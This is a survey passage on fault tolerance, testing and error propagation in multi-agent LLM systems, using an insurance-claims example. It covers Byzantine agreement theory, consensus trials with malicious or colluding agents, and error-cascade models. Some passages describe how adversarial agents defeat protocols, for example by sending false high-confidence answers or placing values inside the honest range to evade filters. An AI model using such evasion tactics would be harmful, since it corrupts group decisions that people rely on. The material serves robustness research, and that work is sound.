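# Trustworthy decentralised AI systems: fault tolerance, testing and tracking how faults spread

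## What a decentralised AI system is and how it can go wrong

A decentralised AI system is a set of AI components that run on different machines, depend on one another's output and have more than one owner between them. For example, a purchasing agent and the supplier's agent it bargains with are part of such a system. Engineers were asking before AI whether a system can keep working when one part breaks or sends out false information. They have developed a large body of theory on this for ordinary computers, but it only partly applies to language models.

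### Agents and multi-agent systems

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when software around it lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool such as a database query, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems.

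The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and keeps the state of the task. A harness can break while the model still works, so the two need separate names. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the tools and memory a "scaffold", but a single term for both is enough for studying faults.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share an environment, so that one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. The shared environment can be as simple as a file that both can edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each has its own context. The system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which, and a handoff is the passing of a task, result or piece of evidence from one agent to another.

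A motor insurer, for example, might have a claims agent that reads what a policyholder sends in after an accident and opens a case. The claims agent hands the case to an assessment agent, which works out what the policy covers and how much to pay. The assessment agent prices the damage by consulting a repairer's agent, which runs on the repairer's own systems.

### Distributed and decentralised

A distributed system has components that run on several machines and communicate over a network. If the insurer's two agents run in different data centres, they form a distributed system, but the insurer can still read both agents' logs, rewrite the agents and switch them off. A decentralised system is a distributed system in which no single party can inspect, change or stop every component. The claims system is decentralised because it also includes the repairer's agent.

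Not everyone uses "decentralised" this way. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, found no definition accepted across computer science, and found that the term is often confused with "distributed". Their recurring example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines the updates. Because every update passes through that server, the network forms a star, the textbook layout of a centralised system, yet researchers often call it decentralised because the data stay on the devices. Szeląg and colleagues propose stating what a claim of decentralisation refers to, such as ownership or authority, and judging each separately.

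For faults, the important question is who controls the system, because someone has to detect a fault, repair it and stop its effects, and the location of the machines doesn't show who can. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identity, defines the terms this way: "decentralization is about control and distribution is about place." A survey of voting ledgers, *SoK* (2018), quotes a stricter definition, which also requires that no authority has the full trust of all the others. *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats place and authority as independent choices. By its account, federated learning spreads the computing but can leave authority central, while several institutions that jointly govern one supercomputer share authority but keep the computing in one place.

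### Three levels of common governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two agents that interact. They arrive at three levels.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their goals and permissions and can shut them all down. The insurer's own two agents, considered on their own, are at this level.

Governance is federated when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. If the repairer belongs to the insurer's approved network, for example, a contract sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are resolved. A shared technical layer can enforce message formats, check identities and do some monitoring. Each company still governs only its own agents, so the insurer cannot read the repairer's logs or test the repairer's agent unless the agreement allows it.

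Open environments have no common authority. The policyholder picks a garage that the insurer has never dealt with, and the garage's agent makes contact over the public internet. Reid and colleagues advise treating any such counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it looks, because an adversary can easily fake good behaviour. Participants can still create some order by voluntarily adopting shared standards, but the registries and reputation systems this would need were mostly immature in 2026.

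Federated and open systems are the decentralised ones. An operator can end up running one by accident. For example, a claims portal meant for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an AI agent to fill in the form.

The three levels are an analytical scheme for working out who could act on a fault, and they don't show how often faults occur. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 multi-agent coordination by design was still rare. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents. Where companies did chain agents together, often only one was active at a time, and it received the whole original context, which leaves little to misunderstand. Automation across company boundaries was often one-sided. For instance, agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's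 suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The claims system with its three agents is therefore somewhat more advanced than what most of these firms were running.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The qualifier "adjudged or hypothesized" matters because people may well disagree about the cause when several agents are involved.

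A misread date shows the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. An accident happens on 3 July 2026, and the policyholder's form gives the date as 03-07-2026. The claims agent reads the month first and records 7 March. The fault is the lack of a rule about date order, and the error is the wrong date in the case file. If the policy began in May, the assessment agent finds no cover for March and the insurer rejects a valid claim, which is the failure. If the policy had been running since January, the wrong date would probably have done no harm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure. The fault existed before this claim, but it was dormant while the forms carried dates like 25-07-2026, which can be read only one way. It became active with the first ambiguous date.

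The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The assessment agent uses the claims agent's service, so a failure of the claims agent is an external fault for the assessment agent. An external fault does damage only if the system has a vulnerability that lets it, in this case an assessment step that accepts the date without checking the original form.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep giving correct service while some components are faulty. Systems usually achieve it through redundancy, where several components do the same work so that a correct result survives when one is wrong. The insurer could run a second assessment agent and compare the answers. This helps less if the two agents have correlated failures, meaning they go wrong on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent.

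### Four ways for a claim to go wrong

Suppose the repairer's server goes down just after the assessment agent has asked for a quote. This is a crash fault, in which a component stops and sends nothing more. It is the mildest fault because a missing reply is noticeable. With a time limit on replies, the harness can send the case to a human, so the customer gets a delay rather than the wrong service.

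A Byzantine fault is worse, because the faulty component keeps running but behaves arbitrarily, which can include sending different false messages to different recipients. For example, the repairer's agent might quote the assessment agent $4,000 for the repair but tell the claims agent, which writes to the customer, that the car is beyond repair. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. The paper is about malfunctioning computers, and the fault does not require malice. A language model can cause one by giving two different answers to the same question.

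In an error cascade, one component makes an error and others accept it, build on it and pass it along. Suppose the repairer's agent misreads a photograph and quotes for a new door when the old one only needs repainting. The assessment agent approves the quote. The claims agent sets the money aside and confirms the new door to the customer, and next month another agent uses the case as a benchmark for similar damage. Every step after the misreading was ordinary work on a bad input, and the consequences grew with each one. This is one reason that an earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), argues that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. The report makes this argument about agents inside a single organisation, where control is greatest.

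A silent failure raises no alarm when it occurs. The insurer pays for the door, every message has the right format, every agent marks its task complete, and nobody opens the file again until an audit. Such failures are more likely when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the fields "delivery_date = 03-07-2026" and "quantity = 18". The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July, and each acts consistently with its own reading.

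### What language models change

All of this could happen with conventional software. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) name three classical problems that take a new form when a component is a language-model agent.

An agent's output varies between runs, which makes it harder to repeat a request safely. Conventional systems attach an idempotence key to each request, a label that lets the receiver recognise a duplicate and carry out the request only once. But an agent's model writes the request afresh each time. If the assessment agent gets no confirmation of a repair booking and tries again, the new request may have different wording or contents, and a key derived from the old one may not match. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026. In LIMBO, when a write was still in progress or had arrived twice, leading models duplicated it in 56–74%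 of episodes. Attaching a key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, a simple retry after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Both benchmarks create these situations deliberately, so their rates are not estimates for everyday work, but the LIMBO result shows that idempotence keys still work when they are built in.

Variation makes testing harder too. Two runs from the same state can end differently, so one successful run is weak evidence and testers have to repeat each trial.

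Messages are largely free text, so their meaning can be wrong even when their form is valid. An ordinary integrity check can confirm that a message arrived as the sender wrote it, but not that the car it describes needs a door. Fixed fields for the claim number, incident date and amount help a good deal, since an empty field is easy to catch, but they do not settle what "authorised" means at the other company. Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that, when tool faults were deliberately injected, agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%.

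Agents act on outside services that the system cannot roll back. A standard recovery method is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the state when everything was working, and return to it after a failure. The insurer can restore its own agents this way, but doing so does not reverse the payment or cancel the door that the repairer has already ordered. Databases that span several organisations have always had this problem. Agent software often makes it worse by not recording which outside actions it has already taken, so a restored agent may pay again. Undoing an action at another company depends on that company's goodwill, a dispute procedure or the courts, all far slower than the agents.

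Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented purchase. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, notices during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one firm, somebody would cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

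### Three aims and the evidence on them

Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one whose service "can justifiably be trusted". Most of the difficulty is in justifying that trust, which for decentralised AI involves three aims. The first is to tolerate faults, so that the insurance claim is handled correctly even when the repairer's agent is down or wrong. The second is to test behaviour before and during use, which requires a test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether observed behaviour is correct. The third is to follow a fault as it spreads, usually through traces, which are recorded sequences of messages, tool calls and results. Decentralisation makes each aim harder. The insurer cannot repair the repairer's agent, cannot put it in a test environment without permission, and cannot trace a fault beyond its own logs.

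The evidence on these aims is uneven. Proofs and mathematical models give firm conclusions about any system that meets their assumptions, but real agents may not meet them. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though mostly in small artificial settings. They include fault injection, in which researchers deliberately introduce faults to see how a system responds. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Operating records come from real use but contain only what the operator chose to log. Annotated failures, which are failed runs that a person or a model has read and labelled, give the most detail about how an error travelled, but they leave out successful runs. Incident reports show real damage, but they are the most skewed evidence. Reid and colleagues note that public databases record a harm only once it is public, and that companies mostly keep the subtler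 failures they find to themselves.

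## Proofs about agreement among faulty machines, and trials with language models

The firmest results on fault tolerance are theorems from the early 1980s about how a group of machines can agree when some of them are faulty. They establish how many faulty members a group can have and still agree, and the conditions under which no method can ensure agreement. The theorems concern ordinary computers that run a fixed program. Since 2025, several research groups have tested language-model agents in similar settings, and some report success with far more faulty members than the theorems seem to allow.

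### Three components and one traitor

In the earlier example, the repairer's agent reports "repair" to the assessment agent and "write-off" to the claims agent. The insurer's two agents compare what they received and try to settle on one version. Lamport and colleagues describe the same problem using a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and set two conditions. All honest receivers must act on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

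If any one of three components may be faulty, no exchange of messages can ensure both conditions. The proof compares situations that a component cannot distinguish from the messages it receives.

1. Suppose the repairer's agent is honest and sends "repair" to both of the insurer's agents. The assessment agent is faulty and tells the claims agent that it received "write-off". The claims agent must act on "repair", because an honest sender sent it.
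2. Now suppose the repairer's agent is faulty. It sends "repair" to the claims agent and "write-off" to the assessment agent, which truthfully passes this on. The claims agent has received exactly the same two messages as before, so it again acts on "repair".
3. Meanwhile the assessment agent has received "write-off" directly and "repair" second-hand. It would have received the same messages from an honest repairer's agent and a faulty claims agent, so it must act on "write-off".

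The two honest agents have acted on different values. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty component can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about such protocols often goes wrong, and they refer readers to their earlier paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), for a rigorous proof.

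A simulation argument extends the result to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six components tolerate two faulty ones. Three machines could then run two components each. One faulty machine would corrupt only two components, which the protocol tolerates, so the three machines would reach agreement despite the faulty one. Since that is impossible, no such protocol exists. The same reasoning rules out every group of 3f or fewer components with f faulty ones, which makes 3f + 1 the minimum. Settling for rough agreement does not lower it. Generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another need just as many loyal members, so agents that only want similar repair prices cannot manage with a smaller group either.

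A group of four components can tolerate one that is faulty. The sender gives its value to the other three, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the sender works correctly, at most one of the three values is wrong, so the majority is right. If the sender is faulty, the other three all work correctly, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result. Repeating the relay step extends the method to any number of faulty components, given enough components in total, but the number of messages grows quickly, from nine for one faulty component among four to 156 for two among seven.

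Many later protocols count votes instead. In a group of 3f + 1 members, at most f of them faulty, a decision stands once a quorum of 2f + 1 members has voted for it. Requiring more votes would let f faulty members block every decision by staying silent. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 members, because their sizes add up to 4f + 2 and the group has only 3f + 1 members. At most f of the shared members are faulty, so at least one is honest. Honest members vote for only one value, so two quorums can never approve conflicting values.

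### Signatures and time limits

The three-component argument depends on the receivers being unable to prove what the sender told them, and digital signatures provide that proof. If the repairer's agent signs its messages, the insurer's two agents can show each other a signed "repair" and a signed "write-off". Both can then detect that the repairer's agent is faulty and apply the same fallback, such as sending the case to a person. Lamport and colleagues prove that unforgeable signatures let all honest receivers obtain the same value from a sender, however many components are faulty. A majority vote among the members still needs more honest votes than faulty ones, so the minimum for voting becomes 2f + 1 members, the number that Pease and colleagues found sufficient with signatures.

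This saving requires a time limit on messages, so that members can tell when one is missing. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, a member cannot safely wait for more than 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 replies, and agreement again depends on the overlap between quorums. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes at least 3f + 1 agents, although its protocol uses signatures.

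Agreement is harder still without any time limits. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) consider a network that delivers every message intact but may take arbitrarily long, with components that have no synchronised clocks and cannot use timeouts. They prove that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions if even one component may crash. This holds even if no component sends false messages, because the others cannot tell a crashed component from a slow one.

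Their proof considers states in which both outcomes, say "pay" and "reject", are still possible. At least one starting state must be of this kind. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, changing the components' inputs one at a time would at some point flip the result, so two starting states with different outcomes would differ in only one component's input. If that component crashed before sending anything, the others could not tell the two states apart and would have to reach the same decision from both, which is a contradiction. The second half of the proof shows that from any undecided state some order of deliveries leads to another undecided one, so an unlucky order of deliveries can postpone the decision for ever.

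Fischer and colleagues point out that the theorem does not make agreement impossible in practice. Engineers can add time limits, or accept a protocol that uses random choices and finishes with probability 1. Language-model agents' response times vary widely, so with a short time limit, a slow honest agent counts as faulty and uses up part of the allowance f.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees rest on assumptions that designers of conventional systems can often meet. Language-model agents strain each of them.

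The protocols need a known limit on the number of faulty components. An agent that answers honestly but wrongly counts as faulty for that question, so the number changes from question to question and nobody knows it in advance. The number can also jump from none to all, because related models may make the same mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that Byzantine quorums count faulty members but typically do not model errors that members share through related training data or prompts.

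Identities also have to be fixed, since each member gets one vote. A single company can assign them, but in an open environment one operator could register ten agents under ten names and get ten votes. A signature ties a message to a cryptographic key but does not show that two keys have different owners.

Honest components must follow the protocol exactly, and majority voting also assumes that they produce the same output from the same input. Two copies of an assessment agent that see the same photograph may write "replace the door skin" and "new outer panel needed", which a conventional protocol treats as two different votes. Xu and colleagues tried to compare meanings instead, using an encoder, a program that turns texts into vectors so that similar texts are separated by small angles. They accepted answers within 0.65 radians of a central one. A tenth of the honest answers lay more than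 0.992 radians from the centre of their group, while answers with the right verdict but deliberately corrupted reasoning lay at a median of 0.58 to 0.85 radians, so the filter could not separate honest answers from corrupted ones. A stricter output format helped far more than a better filter would have, because it reduced the spread of honest answers twentyfold without bringing the attacks any closer.

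Agents also change their answers, whereas a component in the model of Fischer and colleagues can never revise its output once it has decided. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes groups whose majority shifts from round to round as members read one another's reasoning, so a vote may record a majority that is about to change. A harness can freeze an answer once an agent has committed to it, but someone still has to choose when to freeze it.

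Finally, the protocols make honest agents agree on a value, but that value may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues say that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values and that their solution only ensures that all processors use the same one. If the repairer's agent misreads the photograph and sends "new door" to everybody, a perfect protocol makes every honest agent agree on a new door. They suggest redundant inputs, which here would mean a second repairer.

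Xu and colleagues found a related weakness in their own protocol, although every stated theorem about it was correct. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence" for a claim, and two faulty agents voted "support". The published tie-break rule resolved the resulting five-all tie as "support". Three honest and two faulty signatures were enough for a valid certificate, so the group certified the view of a minority of the honest agents. A four-line change fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote.

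### Trials of agreement on a number

In the simplest trials, agents have to agree on a number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave each honest agent a random starting value between 0 and 50, and the agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent proposed a value with a short justification, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds had voted to stop, or failed after 50 rounds. It succeeded, reaching what they call valid consensus, if all honest agents held the same value and that value was one of their starting values.

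The first 600 runs had no Byzantine agents, and only 41.6% of them succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding even one Byzantine agent to eight honest ones made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped with an invalid result.

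Both are small models, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. The result does show how much the classical theorems depend on the protocol. If no members were faulty, an ordinary program could finish this task in one round by having everyone adopt the lowest proposal. The agents had instructions to help the group converge but no common rule for doing so.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added such a rule. They put 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, in a similar game with a growing number of Byzantine agents. The honest agents succeeded if they all ended on the same number, whichever it was. This group could tolerate seven faulty members under the classical bound, but unaided agents often failed with two. The researchers then sorted the proposals before each round and removed a fixed number of the highest and lowest, a filter that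 dates from the 1980s.

When the exact number of Byzantine agents was known, filtered groups agreed in nearly every run. Nobody would know that number in practice, so Anand and Pappas also tried removing six values from each end when there were only zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Unfiltered groups agreed in six, three and two of ten runs respectively, while filtered groups agreed in all ten each time. Overestimating the number of faults did no harm in these runs. They did not test underestimating it, which is the more dangerous mistake. The gain at zero Byzantine agents suggests that the filter works partly by simplifying the task, since it leaves each agent only a few central values to choose from.

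The filter kept working with more than seven Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas explain that these agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values automatically, and that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. The filter also needs values that can be put in order, such as repair prices, so it does not work on free-text explanations.

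### Trials that score the right answer

Other researchers give the agents questions with known answers and count how often the group gets them right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents stayed reliable on school mathematics even when six members were malicious, whereas their conventional agents failed when more than two or three were.

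According to the appendix, the six "malicious" agents in this trial ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini. All seven had the same prompt to act as a helpful assistant and solve the problem, and the attack strategies listed in the appendix specify only where in the network the weaker model sits. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions on which the two models differed, but the weaker model still got many of them right. In the fully connected group, 62.86% of individual answers were correct before any exchange, which is an average of 4.4 agents out of seven. At most one of those was the honest agent, so the "malicious" agents were right more than half the time. After the exchange, 81.43% of individual answers were correct, and the group was right on nine of the ten questions.

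The same set-up did worse on ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The group got eight right when every agent could message every other directly, but only one when all messages passed through a weaker agent at the centre of a star network.

Zheng and colleagues then built a protocol, CP-WBFT, that weighs answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, counting supporters only to break ties. One version asks each agent how confident it is. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, using a classifier trained to recognise correct answers.

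The activation version faced a harder test, in which only the honest agent was right at the start. The group's final answer was still right on all ten mathematics questions in every network layout, and in the fully connected group all seven agents ended up correct. The correct minority prevailed because of the classifier rather than the vote. This version also requires access to the internals of every agent, which separate owners are unlikely to grant.

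In the other version, an agent can lie about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that sent wrong answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. On 100 competition mathematics problems in a fully connected network, CP-WBFT cut the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on a contest when working alone, but 10% when they used CP-WBFT with three adversaries. The strong agents had followed the protocol exactly, which required them to give up correct answers for more confident wrong ones.

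Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should itself judge the answers it receives. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards up to F of its neighbours' lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. F is the assumed maximum number of faulty neighbours for any one agent. In the same two trials, the strong agents' results fell from 81% to 78% and from 100% to 93%.

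The protocol limited the damage, but those strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. Weak agents improved from 26% to 34% on the competition problems. In a trial with smaller open models, strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and weak ones from 42% to 55%. Six rounds among seven agents take 91 model calls per question.

The accompanying proof is narrower than a classical agreement theorem. If the network has enough connections, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. An overconfident agent can therefore discard correct answers and stay wrong, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one kind of adversary.

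*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a protocol that has no leader, because a faulty leader can delay a group or push through a mediocre proposal. Worker agents answer independently, and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The protocol combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. The geometric median is also used in training models on untrusted machines. Jo and Park assume signed messages, a known limit on delays and an honest majority in both groups.

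The protocol chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for leader-based voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for voting with a simple majority, but they did not run those protocols in full. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down the list with the two-thirds quorum and in the middle with the simple majority, so the comparison largely reflects those assumptions.

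They tested resistance to attack on a single question. One worker inserted advertisements and altered numbers in its answer, and colluding evaluators gave that answer full marks and every honest answer zero. With eight honest evaluators, the corrupted answer lost when there were up to six colluding evaluators but won when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators' scores were also unreliable. Even with only one faulty evaluator, one wrong answer ranked above two correct ones.

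### Success beyond one third

Six malicious members out of seven and six colluding evaluators out of fourteen both exceed the one-third limit, but these results do not contradict the theorem. Below one third, the theorem guarantees that a suitable protocol exists. Above it, if messages are unsigned, the faulty members can defeat any given protocol by behaving in some particular way. A group can therefore survive many attacks above the limit, and a group of agents without a suitable protocol can fail below it.

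In the proof, faulty machines do damage by sending different messages to different recipients. None of the five trials included this behaviour. Berdoz and colleagues explicitly ruled it out, and in Anand and Pappas's game each agent broadcasts one proposal per round. As Lamport and colleagues point out before they introduce the traitorous commander, honest members who all receive the same messages can agree by applying the same rule to them, however many liars there are. Jo and Park's protocol would handle conflicting messages, but it uses signatures and a time limit, and the one-third limit does not apply under those conditions.

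The trials also use different measures of consensus. Berdoz and colleagues, and Anand and Pappas, measure whether honest agents end up with the same value, while Zheng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Jo and Park measure whether answers are correct. With six malicious members out of seven, the only honest agent trivially agrees with itself, a case in which Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous.

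An agent can still reach the right answer when a large majority of the others are faulty, provided it can check the answer itself. A model that receives six wrong solutions to a school mathematics problem can work through the problem again, and one sound solution may persuade it. A lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem cannot work out by reasoning what the commander told somebody else. Agents from different companies face both kinds of question. An insurer's agents can recalculate the total on a repairer's invoice, but they need signed messages or enough independent witnesses to establish what the repairer's agent promised the customer.

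## Mathematical models of how errors spread between agents

The agreement theorems take the number of faulty members as given and do not describe how a mistake spreads from one agent to another. Researchers model this spread mainly by tracking the size of an error as it moves through a workflow or by counting the agents that come to accept a false claim.

### Errors that shrink or grow at each step

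In a simple model of a workflow, each agent multiplies the error it receives by some factor. Suppose error is measured from 0 to 1 by how far a message differs from what it would have been without the fault, and a blurred photograph gives the repairer's agent an input error of 0.5. The repairer's agent multiplies the error by 0.9, the assessment agent by 0.8 and the claims agent by 1.1, so it becomes 0.45, then 0.36, then about 0.40. The claims agent increases the error, but the chain as a whole reduces it because the three factors multiply to about 0.79.

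Suppose the repairer's agent also sends its quote directly to the claims agent, which gives this copy a weight of 0.4. The second path adds 0.18 to the 0.36 that arrives through the assessment agent, and the error leaves at 0.59. The workflow now enlarges the error, even though each agent handles errors as well as it did before.

A checking agent that removes 70% of any error would cut the final error to 0.18 if it came after the claims agent. If it sat between the assessment agent and the claims agent, the final error would be 0.32, because the checker would miss the copy of the error that goes directly to the claims agent.

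This arithmetic assumes that doubling the error in an agent's input doubles the error in its output, that errors from different paths add up and never cancel, and that an agent's factor stays the same from task to task. The misread accident date violates the first assumption because its effect depends on whether the date falls outside the policy period, not on how far off it is.

Agents also introduce new errors. If each one keeps a share α of the previous error and adds a fixed amount c, then the error after step i is

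h(i) = α·h(i−1) + c.

When α is below 1, old errors fade, but the total error approaches c/(1−α) instead of zero as the chain grows. With α = 0.6 and c = 0.1, that limit is 0.25.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, use this equation, where c is the uncertainty in the original prompt. They did not estimate α, but they measured how errors changed along 500 chains of two or three agents. The agents wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes, and each saw everything earlier agents had written. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a language-model judge supported each one. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. Dividing the last score by the first gives amplification factors of 0.84 and 0.64. A factor below 1 means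 that errors shrank.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. The claim-by-claim records help explain the drop. Between one agent and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were errors that were corrected, 19% were errors that became milder, 21% were errors that persisted, and 7% were errors that got worse. Agents also deleted 11% of claims outright, and in another 4% they distorted or removed correct information.

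The factor of 0.64 probably overstates the benefit of adding agents. Each model's average score in these chains exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. When the order varied, chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.42 when it wrote first, so working from other agents' drafts reduced its errors. But much of the difference between first and last agents came from the choice of model.

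### REPA: measuring agents separately and predicting the whole

A single factor per chain cannot show which agent is responsible or what would happen in a different layout. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates each agent's behaviour separately and then combines the estimates. The model, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), works in four steps.

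1. The researchers run the same question twice with the same models and prompts, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four dimensions: factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.
2. A regression estimates how each agent's input is put together, meaning how much of the disturbance arrives from the original source and how much from each earlier agent. In the insurance example, this step would find the weight of 0.4 on the direct copy.
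3. A separate regression estimates how the agent responds to a disturbed input. The result is a table of four by four numbers, because a factual error in the input may come out partly as an unfaithful use of sources.
4. To predict the effect of a new error, REPA passes it through these estimates in the order of the workflow and uses each agent's predicted output as input for the next. It treats every round of a feedback loop as a new agent, so each workflow has a fixed number of steps.

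In matrix form, let d be the vector of disturbances that the inserted error causes directly in each agent's output, and let W hold the effect of each agent's output on the outputs of the agents that read it. The predicted disturbance is then

(I + W + W² + … + W^L)·d,

where L is the number of handoffs on the longest path. The term W² covers every route with two handoffs, W³ every route with three, and so on. This is the same sum over paths as in the insurance example, with tables in place of single factors.

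Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows: sequential, parallel voting, debate, hierarchical, feedback and mesh. The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia documents. For each test question, REPA predicted the change in the final output from only the size of the disturbance where it entered and the structure of the workflow. The researchers then compared REPA's ranking of the test conditions, from least to most disturbed, with the measured ranking. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the initial disturbance to the final one.

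REPA was only slightly better than the direct regression at predicting how large the change would be. On the scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. The model is therefore more useful for finding the most sensitive set-up than for estimating the damage.

Some of its advantage in ranking may come from knowing where the error entered, because the direct regression used one formula for all entry points in a workflow, although their effects on accuracy differed greatly. Answer accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all agents that read the shared input received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The observer was also not fully blind, since its instructions included information about the inserted error and told it not to use this as evidence.

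REPA predicts susceptibility, the size of the change in the output relative to the size of the inserted error. A susceptibility of 0.4 does not mean a 40% probability of failure, because an answer can change without becoming wrong, and the answer in the undisturbed run may already have been wrong. The model also does not estimate how often errors occur in normal use.

The same reasoning can help to locate a fault. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent's work had deteriorated and subtracted the part attributable to earlier agents. This identified a disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they looked only at each agent's own change. But the disabled agent was always the first in the workflow and returned an obvious placeholder, which is easier to trace than a plausible mistake.

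### Errors that spread like an infection

The other approach, from epidemiology, models each agent as either accepting a false claim or not. The important number is how many other agents each misled agent goes on to mislead.

Suppose each misled agent passes a false claim to five others, and each of them accepts it with a probability of 15%. A misled agent then misleads 0.75 others on average, so each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the first misled agent leads to an average of three more in total. At 30%, a misled agent misleads 1.5 others on average, and the fifth generation has an average of between seven and eight agents. Even then, about a third of outbreaks die out because, by chance, the first few agents mislead nobody.

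These figures assume that all agents have the same number of contacts and the same probability of accepting the claim, that each decides independently, and that there are always enough agents that have not yet received it. Copies of one model may not decide independently. If they all react to a given claim in the same way, an average acceptance rate of 30% could mean that three claims in ten mislead every copy and the other seven mislead none.

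Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, replace the average number of contacts with a dependency graph, a map of which agents' messages each agent reads. In every round, a misled agent persuades each of its readers with probability β, and an agent that has accepted the claim drops it at rate δ. If s_i is the probability that agent i currently accepts the claim, its value in the next round is

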